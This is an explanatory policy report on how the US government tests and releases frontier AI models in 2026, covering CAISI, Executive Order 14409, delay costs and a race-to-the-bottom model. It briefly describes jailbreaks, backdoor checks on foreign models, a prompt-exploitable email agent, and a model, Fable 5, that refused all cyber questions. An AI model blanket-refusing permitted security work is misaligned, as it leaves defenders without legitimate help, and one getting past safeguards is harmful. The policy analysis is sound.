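# How the United States tests and releases frontier AI models: the goal of being fastest and best, and the case for restricting access

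## The goal, the agencies and the terms

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In the United States, private companies build them and agree to let federal offices test some of them before the public can use them. The Trump administration has wanted American models to reach users quickly and the government to understand their dangers early. These aims conflict whenever a test finds something worrying. In June 2026, the government's intervention took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days, as Rasser recounted in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

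### Models, tests and releases

Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) use "leading-edge" as a synonym for "frontier," and a model that was leading-edge a year ago may not be now. A policy on frontier models therefore needs a way to identify which models it currently covers. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

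An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Some evaluations measure what the model can do. For example, testers might give it a program with a flaw and see whether it can find the flaw and write code that exploits it. Others measure how the model behaves, such as whether it stays within its instructions during a long task. Testers also attack a model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from helping with dangerous tasks. A safeguard may be training that makes the model refuse, or a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and blocks the dangerous ones. A jailbreak is a technique that gets past safeguards. A universal jailbreak gets the model to help with a whole class of harmful tasks, and a narrow one with only a few. The difference matters a good deal when officials judge how serious a jailbreak is.

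Deployment means making a model available to the public or to a chosen group, and a pre-deployment evaluation takes place before that. In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group of users and adds more later. The first users are often "trusted partners", organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure that get the model before its general release. The developer can cut off access to a model that runs on servers it controls, but not to an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download and run.

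One model can serve both defenders and attackers because much of their work is the same. A security engineer protecting a hospital has the model read the hospital's software, look for a mistake that would let an outsider in, and write a short program to prove that the mistake can be exploited. A criminal would ask for the same steps. The engineer then writes a patch, while the criminal runs the program against somebody's network. The patch has to be installed on every vulnerable machine, because the criminal needs only one unpatched machine to get in.

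The wording of a request seldom shows whether an engineer or a criminal is asking, so a safeguard strict enough to stop criminals is likely to stop engineers too. Matthew Ferren's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how critics faulted the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 because its new model, Fable 5, refused all cyber-related questions and sent users to weaker models instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares advanced models with sensors, lasers and avionics, older technologies that have both civilian and military uses. Biology poses the same problem, since a model that helps find cures could also help someone make a pathogen.

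### What officials have said they want

The administration has set out its goal in several statements. The longest, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, recommends actions for federal agencies and places no duties on AI companies. Its introduction, which the Washington think tank CNAS annotated in *Noteworthy* (2025), is about the country's need to "innovate faster and more comprehensively than our competitors" in both developing and distributing the technology.

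Near its end, AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a policy database's copy of the administration's plan, sets the aim of being "at the Forefront of Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models". These risks include cyberattacks, new security vulnerabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The administration reasoned that because America leads in AI, the dangers in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. On this view, testing an American model also provides information about foreign models that do not exist yet. This works only while America leads, because if a rival's model came first, tests at home would be too late to serve as a warning.

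The plan gives most of the testing work to CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office within NIST at the Commerce Department. CAISI is to lead evaluations of American frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. It is also to examine adversaries' models for backdoors and other malicious behaviour, and to assess how they compare with American models and how widely they are being adopted. With national security agencies and research institutions, it is to build new tests and keep them up to date. CAISI is also to help write guidance for agencies that want to run their own evaluations, and to host meetings at least twice a year where officials and researchers share what they have learned about building tests. Finally, it is to check Chinese models for censorship and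 Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate".

The second official text is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In its purpose section, President Trump promised to work with industry so that "the best and most secure technology is deployed rapidly". The phrase is narrower in context, because the sentence also covers confronting threats to the country, and the policy statement after it deals largely with hardening computer systems and preventing the theft of American technology. The case for getting models to everyone quickly rests more on the Action Plan.

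Accounts differ on how far the order departed from earlier policy. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* calls it a "notable evolution" because the administration's earlier measures had mostly reduced regulation, while this one gave the government more to do. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as continuing the approach that began with the repeal of President Biden's AI policies. Both readings have some support, since the order opens by attacking "overly burdensome regulation" and then sets up a voluntary process for examining models before their release.

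Commentators combined separate official aims into the claim that the United States should be the fastest country at evaluating AI models, deploying them and learning from them. Neither the plan nor the order contains that wording. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) come close to it in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*. They write that American dominance will require advances in understanding, testing and securing models as well as faster models, whereas people used to treat government testing as the enemy of rapid development.

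### Four things to measure

This goal is useful only if people can tell whether the country is meeting it. It has four parts.

1. The time from a finished model to a test result. The clock starts when a developer has a version it would be willing to release, and stops when the testers give their findings to whoever decides on the release. Developers go on adjusting a model until late in the day, so the starting point needs care. Under the June 2026 order they can approach the government while a model is still "under development", which could save time later.
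2. The soundness of the result. A second competent team should be able to reach the same result, and it should still hold once people are using the model. If a test misses a dangerous ability that the model has, its speed is worth nothing.
3. The time from the result to wide use. Release is only the beginning of this. The Action Plan puts the bottleneck in slow adoption by large, established organisations, with health care as an example, more than in any shortage of models. The clock should therefore run until hospitals, banks and agencies are really working with the model.
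4. What use teaches. Users run into faults that testers never thought of. One can count how many of those faults lead to a better safeguard or a better test, and how long the change takes. The Action Plan has some beginnings of such a system, including a centre for sharing information about AI security threats and trial sites where firms can test AI tools quickly if they commit to sharing the results.

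A gain on one measure can hide a loss on another. An agency could halve its testing time by dropping the hardest tests, but its results would be less sound, and this might not become apparent for months. A developer could release a model the day after a good result, but the model might get little use if its safeguards blocked the people who needed it most.

Outsiders can currently measure little of this. The cyber threshold is secret. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

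### Who does what

CAISI is the companies' main government contact for testing and leads the unclassified evaluations. On the classified side, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence service, determines which models count as covered frontier models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, directs the defence of civilian federal networks. It also helps rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, which may include covered models.

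The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is part of the Commerce Department like CAISI, administers export controls. These require a licence before a technology goes to foreign countries or foreign nationals. BIS is not responsible for testing models, but the shutdown of June 2026 relied on export controls, and they give Commerce a power over released models that CAISI lacks.

The last two agencies are White House offices. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), under Michael Kratsios, advises the President on science and technology, and its director usually also serves as the President's science adviser. The NSA's director is to consult both the National Cyber Director and the science adviser when designating covered models.

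Under the Action Plan, CAISI leads national security testing, but the order, issued less than a year later, does not mention CAISI. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of the new framework and lists Commerce, through NIST's director, among those they are to consult. The Congressional Research Service noted in July 2026 that the order left unclear who should do what in technical work such as building the benchmark.

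### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI, and a third name

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which was founded in 2023 and first renamed in June 2025, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AISI*. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* noted that the Biden administration had set up the institute within NIST only on a temporary basis, and urged the Trump administration and Congress to continue its work. The institute tested models with their developers' consent. Under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST was to receive major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

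Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the institute's mission and dropped "safety" from its name in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. He complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The office would now focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, assess foreign as well as American systems, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

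The way CAISI works changed much less, as it stayed within NIST and kept testing by voluntary agreement. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as partners, and NIST announced that it had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the new instructions. Britain's counterpart also changed its name, to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or SI, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). CAISI, which had already been renamed once, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The exact day of the renaming is uncertain, but NIST revised its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), on 30 September, and the centre's new name was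 in the press by 12 October.

The centre's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the six duties in Lutnick's statement nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The page still lists a recent assessment of a Chinese model under the old name, CAISI, which also appears in the Action Plan and in the testing agreements of May 2026. The new term can mislead, because AI developers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, whereas federal documents now use it for any AI. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the Homeland Security Secretary correcting a reporter's "AI" to "SI" even while every flight in the country was grounded.

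Who directs the centre may matter more than what it is called. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to co-manage the centre, and that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and report to them. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect closeness to the President to bring it more influence and perhaps more money. Too little has been published since the summer for outsiders to check which view is right.

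### Timeline, April to December 2026

- April: The government hired a new director for CAISI and fired the appointee within days.
- 5 May: CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, a date given in Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.
- May: The White House postponed the signing of its AI security order, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) recorded.
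- 2 June: President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, and on 5 June issued a memorandum on AI for national security.
- June: Two leading American models went dark worldwide for 18 days.
- August: The White House finished its voluntary testing framework without publishing it, and Congress began to ask why CAISI's public reports had stopped.
- 29 September: Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a voluntary White House accord on safety practices, described by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*.
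- 12 October: Reuters relayed the report that three senior officials of the renamed centre would move to the White House.
- 8 November: The Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent leader.
- 4 December: President Trump defended "super intelligence" as the more accurate term, while some agencies, Giella found, were still using "AI".

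## The argument for speed and the argument for restriction

People who want frontier models out quickly and people who want to restrict access to them mostly agree on what the models can do, but they disagree about the benefits and drawbacks of delay. Each case rests on several claims that need to be tested separately, because a reader can accept some of them and still reject the conclusion.

### The argument for speed

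1. Foreign developers, above all Chinese ones, are close enough behind that a delay of weeks or months can cost the United States its lead.
2. While a finished model waits for release, the firms and network defenders who could use it go without.
3. Some faults appear only in use, so a later release also means later lessons.
4. Hospitals, banks and the armed forces adopt a model sooner when they trust the tests behind it, so good evaluation speeds deployment.

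If all four hold, the government should let strong models out quickly and make its own testing both fast and good.

Even people who stress the threat from rivals describe a mixed picture. American Global Strategies, a consultancy, argues in *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* that the contest will depend largely on which country innovates and spreads its AI abroad fastest, and that China is quickly closing the gap in every relevant technology. The paper also says that China's great disadvantage is that it trails the United States in technology. The size of the lead matters to both sides of the debate. If a Chinese developer will publish an equally capable model in three months, holding back an American one loses a lot of business and protects the public for three months at most. If the lead is two years, a month's delay loses little business and may improve safety considerably.

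The consultancy also blames overregulation for much of America's trouble, but many of the delays it describes are in construction. Power plants, transmission lines and data centres can wait years for permits, much longer than a review lasting a few weeks.

Aaron Poynton, an executive at an AI company, argued in the Washington Examiner's *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* (2026) that a 90-day delay can be a meaningful competitive gap, because models improve, rivals learn and open-source tools spread in the meantime. The pace of releases gives this some support. In the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), a commission of mostly industry executives counted about eighteen frontier models in eight months. At that rate, six or seven new models would appear during a 90-day review.

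Poynton also objects that a voluntary government review comes to be expected, because lawyers ask whether skipping it creates legal risk, investors take participation as a sign of responsibility, and agencies wonder whether to favour reviewed models when they buy. The article appeared on 1 June 2026 and praised President Trump for declining to sign a draft order on frontier AI; he signed Executive Order 14409 the next day. Poynton's prediction is plausible, but the article gave no example of a voluntary AI review that had become expected in this way. The objection also counts against only some kinds of testing, and a buyer who prefers reviewed models may simply have found the review useful.

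Whether a delay in general release leaves defenders without the model depends on how the developer releases it. A hospital's security team loses nothing from the delay if it is among the trusted partners that get the model early, though only evidence from use can show how much early access has helped defenders. Small firms and independent researchers are seldom among those partners, so the delay does hurt them.

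Nguyen's *Assuring Intelligence*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, offers a good example of use revealing what tests miss. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that manages people's email, calendars and messages, spread quickly in January 2026. Within days, researchers found that an attacker could exploit it with one click and that its official registry of add-ons held more than 230 malicious packages. A laboratory test of the agent alone could hardly have found those packages. But people who had given OpenClaw full access to their computers were at risk while researchers discovered these problems, and a release to a few thousand users might have revealed many of them.

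Learning from AI failures also requires a record of them, but Nguyen points out that no federal system tracks them across industries. Independent researchers built the AI Incident Database, which recorded more than 360 incidents in 2025.

### What a delay costs: a worked example

A measure from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, can be used to estimate roughly what is lost by waiting. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

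A delay of *d* days therefore equals *d*/110 doublings, and the frontier moves on by a factor of 2 to that power.

| Delay | Doublings | Factor | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.13 | 1.09 | about 29.5 hours |
| 30 days | 0.27 | 1.21 | about 33 hours |
| 90 days | 0.82 | 1.77 | about 48 hours |

If the trend holds, someone who receives a model 90 days late will have one that can manage 27-hour tasks when the newest models can manage 48-hour tasks. The two-week delay is hard to notice by comparison.

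METR's estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error raises or lowers every model's horizon together, so it largely cancels out in comparisons between two dates. If the same 10% margin applies to METR's latest doubling time, horizons grow by a factor of about 1.7 to 1.9 in 90 days.

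The choice of tasks makes more difference. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. At that rate, a 90-day delay means losing slightly more than one doubling.

The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. A factor of 1.77 today may therefore represent more real progress than it did when models were working through the short tasks.

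The table may overstate the loss for several reasons. A government review can overlap with the developer's own testing. A 30-day review that starts 20 days before the developer finishes adds only 10 days, or a factor of 1.07. Research also continues inside the company while the model awaits release, so a delay in public access need not slow the next model. Benchmarks may also exaggerate what users are missing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google about real work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's also grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied. If Naam is right, a 90-day delay sets a working engineer back by much less than a factor of 1.77.

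Delays can add up when one office starts only after another has finished, so three successive 30-day waits have the same effect as one 90-day wait. But a fixed 30-day review of every model keeps users only 30 days behind, unless the company needs income or feedback from one model before it can build the next.

The pace of progress may also be rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate that capabilities there were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) reported the estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI). If progress keeps speeding up, a 30-day review will delay more progress next year than it would now.

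### Does trust speed adoption?

If good tests make buyers adopt AI sooner, a government that wants rapid adoption should want more of them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, made a similar argument in a March 2025 filing, before the AI Action Plan existed. IFP (2025) told the government that reliability problems were hindering the military's rapid use of AI. It said the systems' decision-making was opaque, they behaved unexpectedly in new surroundings, and a skilled adversary could exploit weaknesses in their software and hardware.

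IFP also asked for a fast evaluation team focused on national security. It wanted the team in the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, because the institute already had technical staff and the industry trusted its parent agency, NIST. The team would examine unreleased American models as well as foreign ones, assess what they meant for national security and report regularly to senior officials. It had to be fast so that those officials could act on the information in time. In a similar argument in *Lawfare*, Frazier and Rozenshtein expect companies and the armed forces to hold off on using the most powerful models until they are confident that the models are reliable and controllable.

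Nguyen makes the fullest historical argument. American aviation grew with independent crash investigations and a protected system for reporting near misses. Foreign airlines adopted American standards because their insurers and partners asked for them. China's state approval of AI models helps developers at home, where the government controls both supply and demand, but a European purchasing officer cannot justify spending money based on a certificate that colleagues do not recognise.

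Nguyen gives three replies to critics who say such requirements burden innovators. The first is that compliance is a one-time or periodic cost, while distrust accumulates. The second is that Chinese AI sells where price matters most but struggles where somebody is liable for mistakes. The third is that American airlines opposed reporting rules that later gave them a commercial advantage. The first reply is the weakest for frontier models. An aircraft design stays in service for decades, but users may abandon a certified AI model within months. A testing regime that suits aviation could therefore become a permanent expense for AI unless testers can reuse most of their work from one model to the next.

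Large numbers of individuals adopted OpenClaw without any assurance, and businesses later began banning it. Trust therefore seems to matter most to organisations that answer to boards, regulators and insurers. These are also the slow adopters that the Action Plan identifies as a concern.

A related argument is that a country gains more from using nearly-frontier AI throughout its economy than from having a slightly better model. Klaassen and McDonald (2026) make this argument in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, published by the Stimson Center. They cite China's 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction, and the spread of the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI to 260 hospitals. By their figures, only 40% of firms in the United States and Europe had integrated AI into their operations. On this view, delaying a release by a few weeks matters little compared with the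 years a hospital may take to change how it works.

Much of that evidence concerns robots, ports and power grids, which do not depend on having this month's best model. Cybersecurity is different because, if attackers have a model that finds flaws no earlier model could, a defender with last year's model may not find them in time. Klaassen and McDonald themselves acknowledge that small performance gains may be decisive in some military uses.

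They also report a 2025 survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32% in the United States. They cite this gap to argue that wide deployment should require independent evaluation and other safeguards. But they attribute China's high figure to people there having seen technology improve their daily lives over two decades. That supports a link between trust and adoption, but it doesn't show that testing produces trust. The Atlantic Council's commission, whose members included executives from Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Nvidia, also called public trust a prerequisite for competing and gave adoption the same priority as innovation. This agreement is striking because these companies gain so much from fast release. None of these writers measured how much sooner a hospital or a military unit adopts a model after a government test.

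A test can reassure a buyer only if the buyer also learns the result. Classified findings may satisfy the armed forces but won't reassure a community bank, and CAISI has stopped issuing public reports.

### The argument for restriction

1. Some harms are permanent.
2. An attacker needs one flaw, while defenders have to close all of them.
3. Nobody can recall a model's weights once other people have downloaded them.
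4. Competition tempts developers to cut testing short.

Supporters of restriction conclude that when a model has a dangerous ability, its developer or the government should withhold the model or limit who can use it until safeguards or outside defences can counter that ability.

One reason to lean towards waiting is that a developer can still release a model it has held back too long, but it cannot undo the help a model has given someone to build a pathogen. This argument is strongest for biology. Frazier and Rozenshtein hold that models with serious biological or cyber risks should not reach the public until there are reliable safeguards and society is ready for them. The argument is weaker for some cyberattacks, because a company can often restore a damaged system from backups, although it cannot make stolen medical records private again.

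Delay can also cause permanent harm, as when criminals break into a hospital because it lacked the newest defensive tool. Knowing that a harm is permanent does not tell us how likely it is or whether waiting would prevent it. Waiting a month helps only if people use the month to patch systems or improve safeguards, and it is uncertain whether there are enough staff to do so. Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote in May 2026 that CISA, the agency that helps defend hospitals and utilities, had lost about a third of its workforce to budget cuts.

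Attackers have an advantage over defenders partly because they need only one unsecured machine. Suppose a hospital group has 100 machines and a 99% chance of patching each one properly, with independent failures. The chance that all 100 are secure is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so an attacker will find at least one open machine nearly two times in three.

Defenders have advantages that this sum leaves out. They can read their own source code and watch for intruders who have broken into one machine and are trying to reach the next. AI might also remove whole classes of flaws. IFP proposed a federal programme for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software is free of certain errors. Doing this by hand was extremely slow (one small operating-system core took five years to verify), and AI could greatly reduce the work. So the imbalance is real when a new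 model exposes many old flaws, but it may shrink once defenders have had the same model for a while. That favours giving defenders a head start rather than keeping the model from everyone.

The point about weights is true, but it applies only to open-weight models. IFP argues that models that strongly favour attackers in cybersecurity or biology should stay secure, and that the United States should support open release of the rest. Open models are cheaper for many users, who can adapt them without sending confidential data to the developer. However, a thief can steal a closed model's weights and release them. IFP said in 2025 that no AI training centre anywhere could withstand even routine attacks from the most capable state hackers.

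IFP thinks competition is one reason for that weakness. A company that pays for protection against top Chinese hacking groups risks falling behind its American rivals, so each company spends less than would be best for the country.

### How a race can erode safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out the temptation mathematically. Their race model has these assumptions:

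- There are *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. A large µ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. Precautions can only slow a team down.
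- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the others get 1 − *e*. The number *e* stands for enmity. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

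Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all have chosen the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, so it loses ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, every team chooses complete safety.

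This formula shows why more rivals mean more danger. A team with one competitor has an even chance of winning and therefore much to lose from a reckless project. A team with nine competitors probably won't win whatever it does, so it has less to lose by taking a risk.

When every team knows every other team's capability, a close race is very dangerous. The most capable team wins, but its lead over the runner-up, Δ, limits how careful it can be without being overtaken. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake if the leader keeps its safety at or below Δ/*e*. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 and has a 90% chance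 of causing a disaster.

In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams take more risks than strong ones. Setting µ at 2 in the paper's formulas gives the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
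| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, but the rest of the pattern has exceptions. Full information can be safer than private information when skill matters little and enmity is low. Extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

The percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts of real disasters. Armstrong and colleagues list refinements they left out, including vague information about capabilities, levels of enmity that vary between teams, and a race that unfolds over time. Their analysis also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release a new model every few months and can learn from the last one. It does not include a government that tests the winner's AI before it is used.

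The race model leaves out customers, which is its most important omission for American policy. It assumes that safety never helps a team win. If Nguyen is right that banks and hospitals will pay more for a model with credible tests, some safety work helps a company compete, and competition may encourage it. But customers' preferences do little to prevent harms to other people. A bank that cares a great deal whether a model leaks its data may care very little whether the model helps a stranger attack a power station.

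The finding about information bears on who should see test results. A public ranking that shows two companies nearly tied could push both to hurry, while a confidential report to the government would not. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that companies agree on conditions under which none of them will deploy certain capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also favour agreements among teams as a way out of the equilibrium, but warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust such agreements need.

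A similar dispute has already arisen over METR's assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers". This concern is partly different from the one in the race model, where the problem is a rival knowing where it stands, because technical details can also help a rival catch up. Naam called the redactions irresponsible because the public needs such information to judge how fast AI is moving. Both concerns are reasonable, and a summary that gives the level of risk without the methods would partly address both.

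### Where the aims conflict and where testing serves both

The conflict is sharpest when a sound test finds a dangerous ability that the safeguards do not control. Releasing the model exposes people whose systems still have the flaws it can find. Holding it back deprives others of a useful tool, and a rival may release something similar anyway. Officials can use a better test to learn how large the danger is, but they still have to decide who will be worse off, and if the model's weights will be open, they must decide before release.

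Publication brings a smaller conflict. Buyers want detailed results, and the same details may help attackers or spur on competitors.

Much of the argument about speed, however, concerns avoidable delay. If testers start earlier and get the same result in 14 days instead of 30, the effect of the delay in the METR example falls from a factor of 1.21 to 1.09 with no loss of safety. Precise results also help. When testers can show which tasks are dangerous and which safeguards fail, a developer can block those tasks and leave the rest of the model open, which spares security engineers the blanket refusals that critics complained of in Anthropic's Fable 5. When a sound test finds nothing alarming, the developer can release the model at once, and a cautious hospital that sees the result has a reason to start using it.

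## Choosing which models the government tests

A fast and accurate test is of little use if officials give it to the wrong models. Testing too many delays harmless models unnecessarily, while testing too few can let a dangerous one reach the public unexamined. The United States currently makes this choice under section 3 of Executive Order 14409 and a framework that the White House has not published.

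### What section 3 provides

President Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to prepare a secret test of hacking ability and a voluntary arrangement with developers.

Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Cyber capability is the sole criterion, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but is poor at hacking falls outside the definition.

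The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the head of CISA. The words "such a determination" follow a sentence about setting the threshold, so it is unclear whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or does both. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) describes the job as deciding which models meet the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes that the director does both.

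Under clause (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect trade secrets and guard against hackers and untrustworthy insiders. The developer and the government also "collaborate" to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early. The order contains no criteria for choosing them and no rule for settling a disagreement.

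The 30 days come before developers release a model "to other trusted partners", a step that precedes public release, as the Congressional Research Service explained in July. Many accounts get this wrong. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, for example, described a review in the 30 days before public release. Suppose a developer hands over a model on 1 March and uses the full 30 days. Its trusted partners get the model on 31 March, and if they have it to themselves for three weeks, the public gets it on 21 April, 51 days after the handover. The 30 days therefore do not limit how long the public waits, and they are not a minimum either, since a developer can offer ten days or none.

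The order also leaves open what happens on day 31 if the testers are worried or have not finished. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes that the developer then be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons.

Clause (c) rules out using section 3 to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The administration gave up little by including it, because Just Security explains that such a requirement would have been unlawful unless an existing or new statute authorized it. The clause also applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have by law, including export controls. Commerce could therefore restrict two released models in the same month that the President disclaimed licensing.

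### How 90 days became 30

On 19 May, the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and other companies on the planned order, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). President Trump was due to sign the order two days later but called off the signing.

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked draft in full. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Participation was voluntary, and the draft had the same clause against licensing as the signed order, although several later accounts, including The Next Web's, described the 90 days as mandatory.

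David Sacks, the administration's "AI czar", had reportedly gone to the President the night before the planned signing. He argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary process might one day become mandatory. The President told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it", and spoke of protecting the American lead. According to other reports, the signing did not go ahead because the leading chief executives could not come and would have sent deputies. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had written to urge the President to sign.

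The order that President Trump signed on 2 June differed from the draft mainly in cutting the review period from 90 days to 30. It also required the framework's drafters to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director. Neither text explains its choice of review length. The cut followed Sacks's objections, which suggests a political compromise more than an estimate of how long a good test takes. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to identify some risks. On the METR trend, however, the cut reduces the setback from the longest delay from a factor of 1.77 to 1.21.

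### The framework of August 2026

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the final version with a group that also included Meta and Nvidia. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have been working largely from memory.

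Outsiders rely on accounts from people who attended or heard about those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. A source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September summed up the government's definition as "you know what I mean".

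Several other reported terms affect how the review would work:

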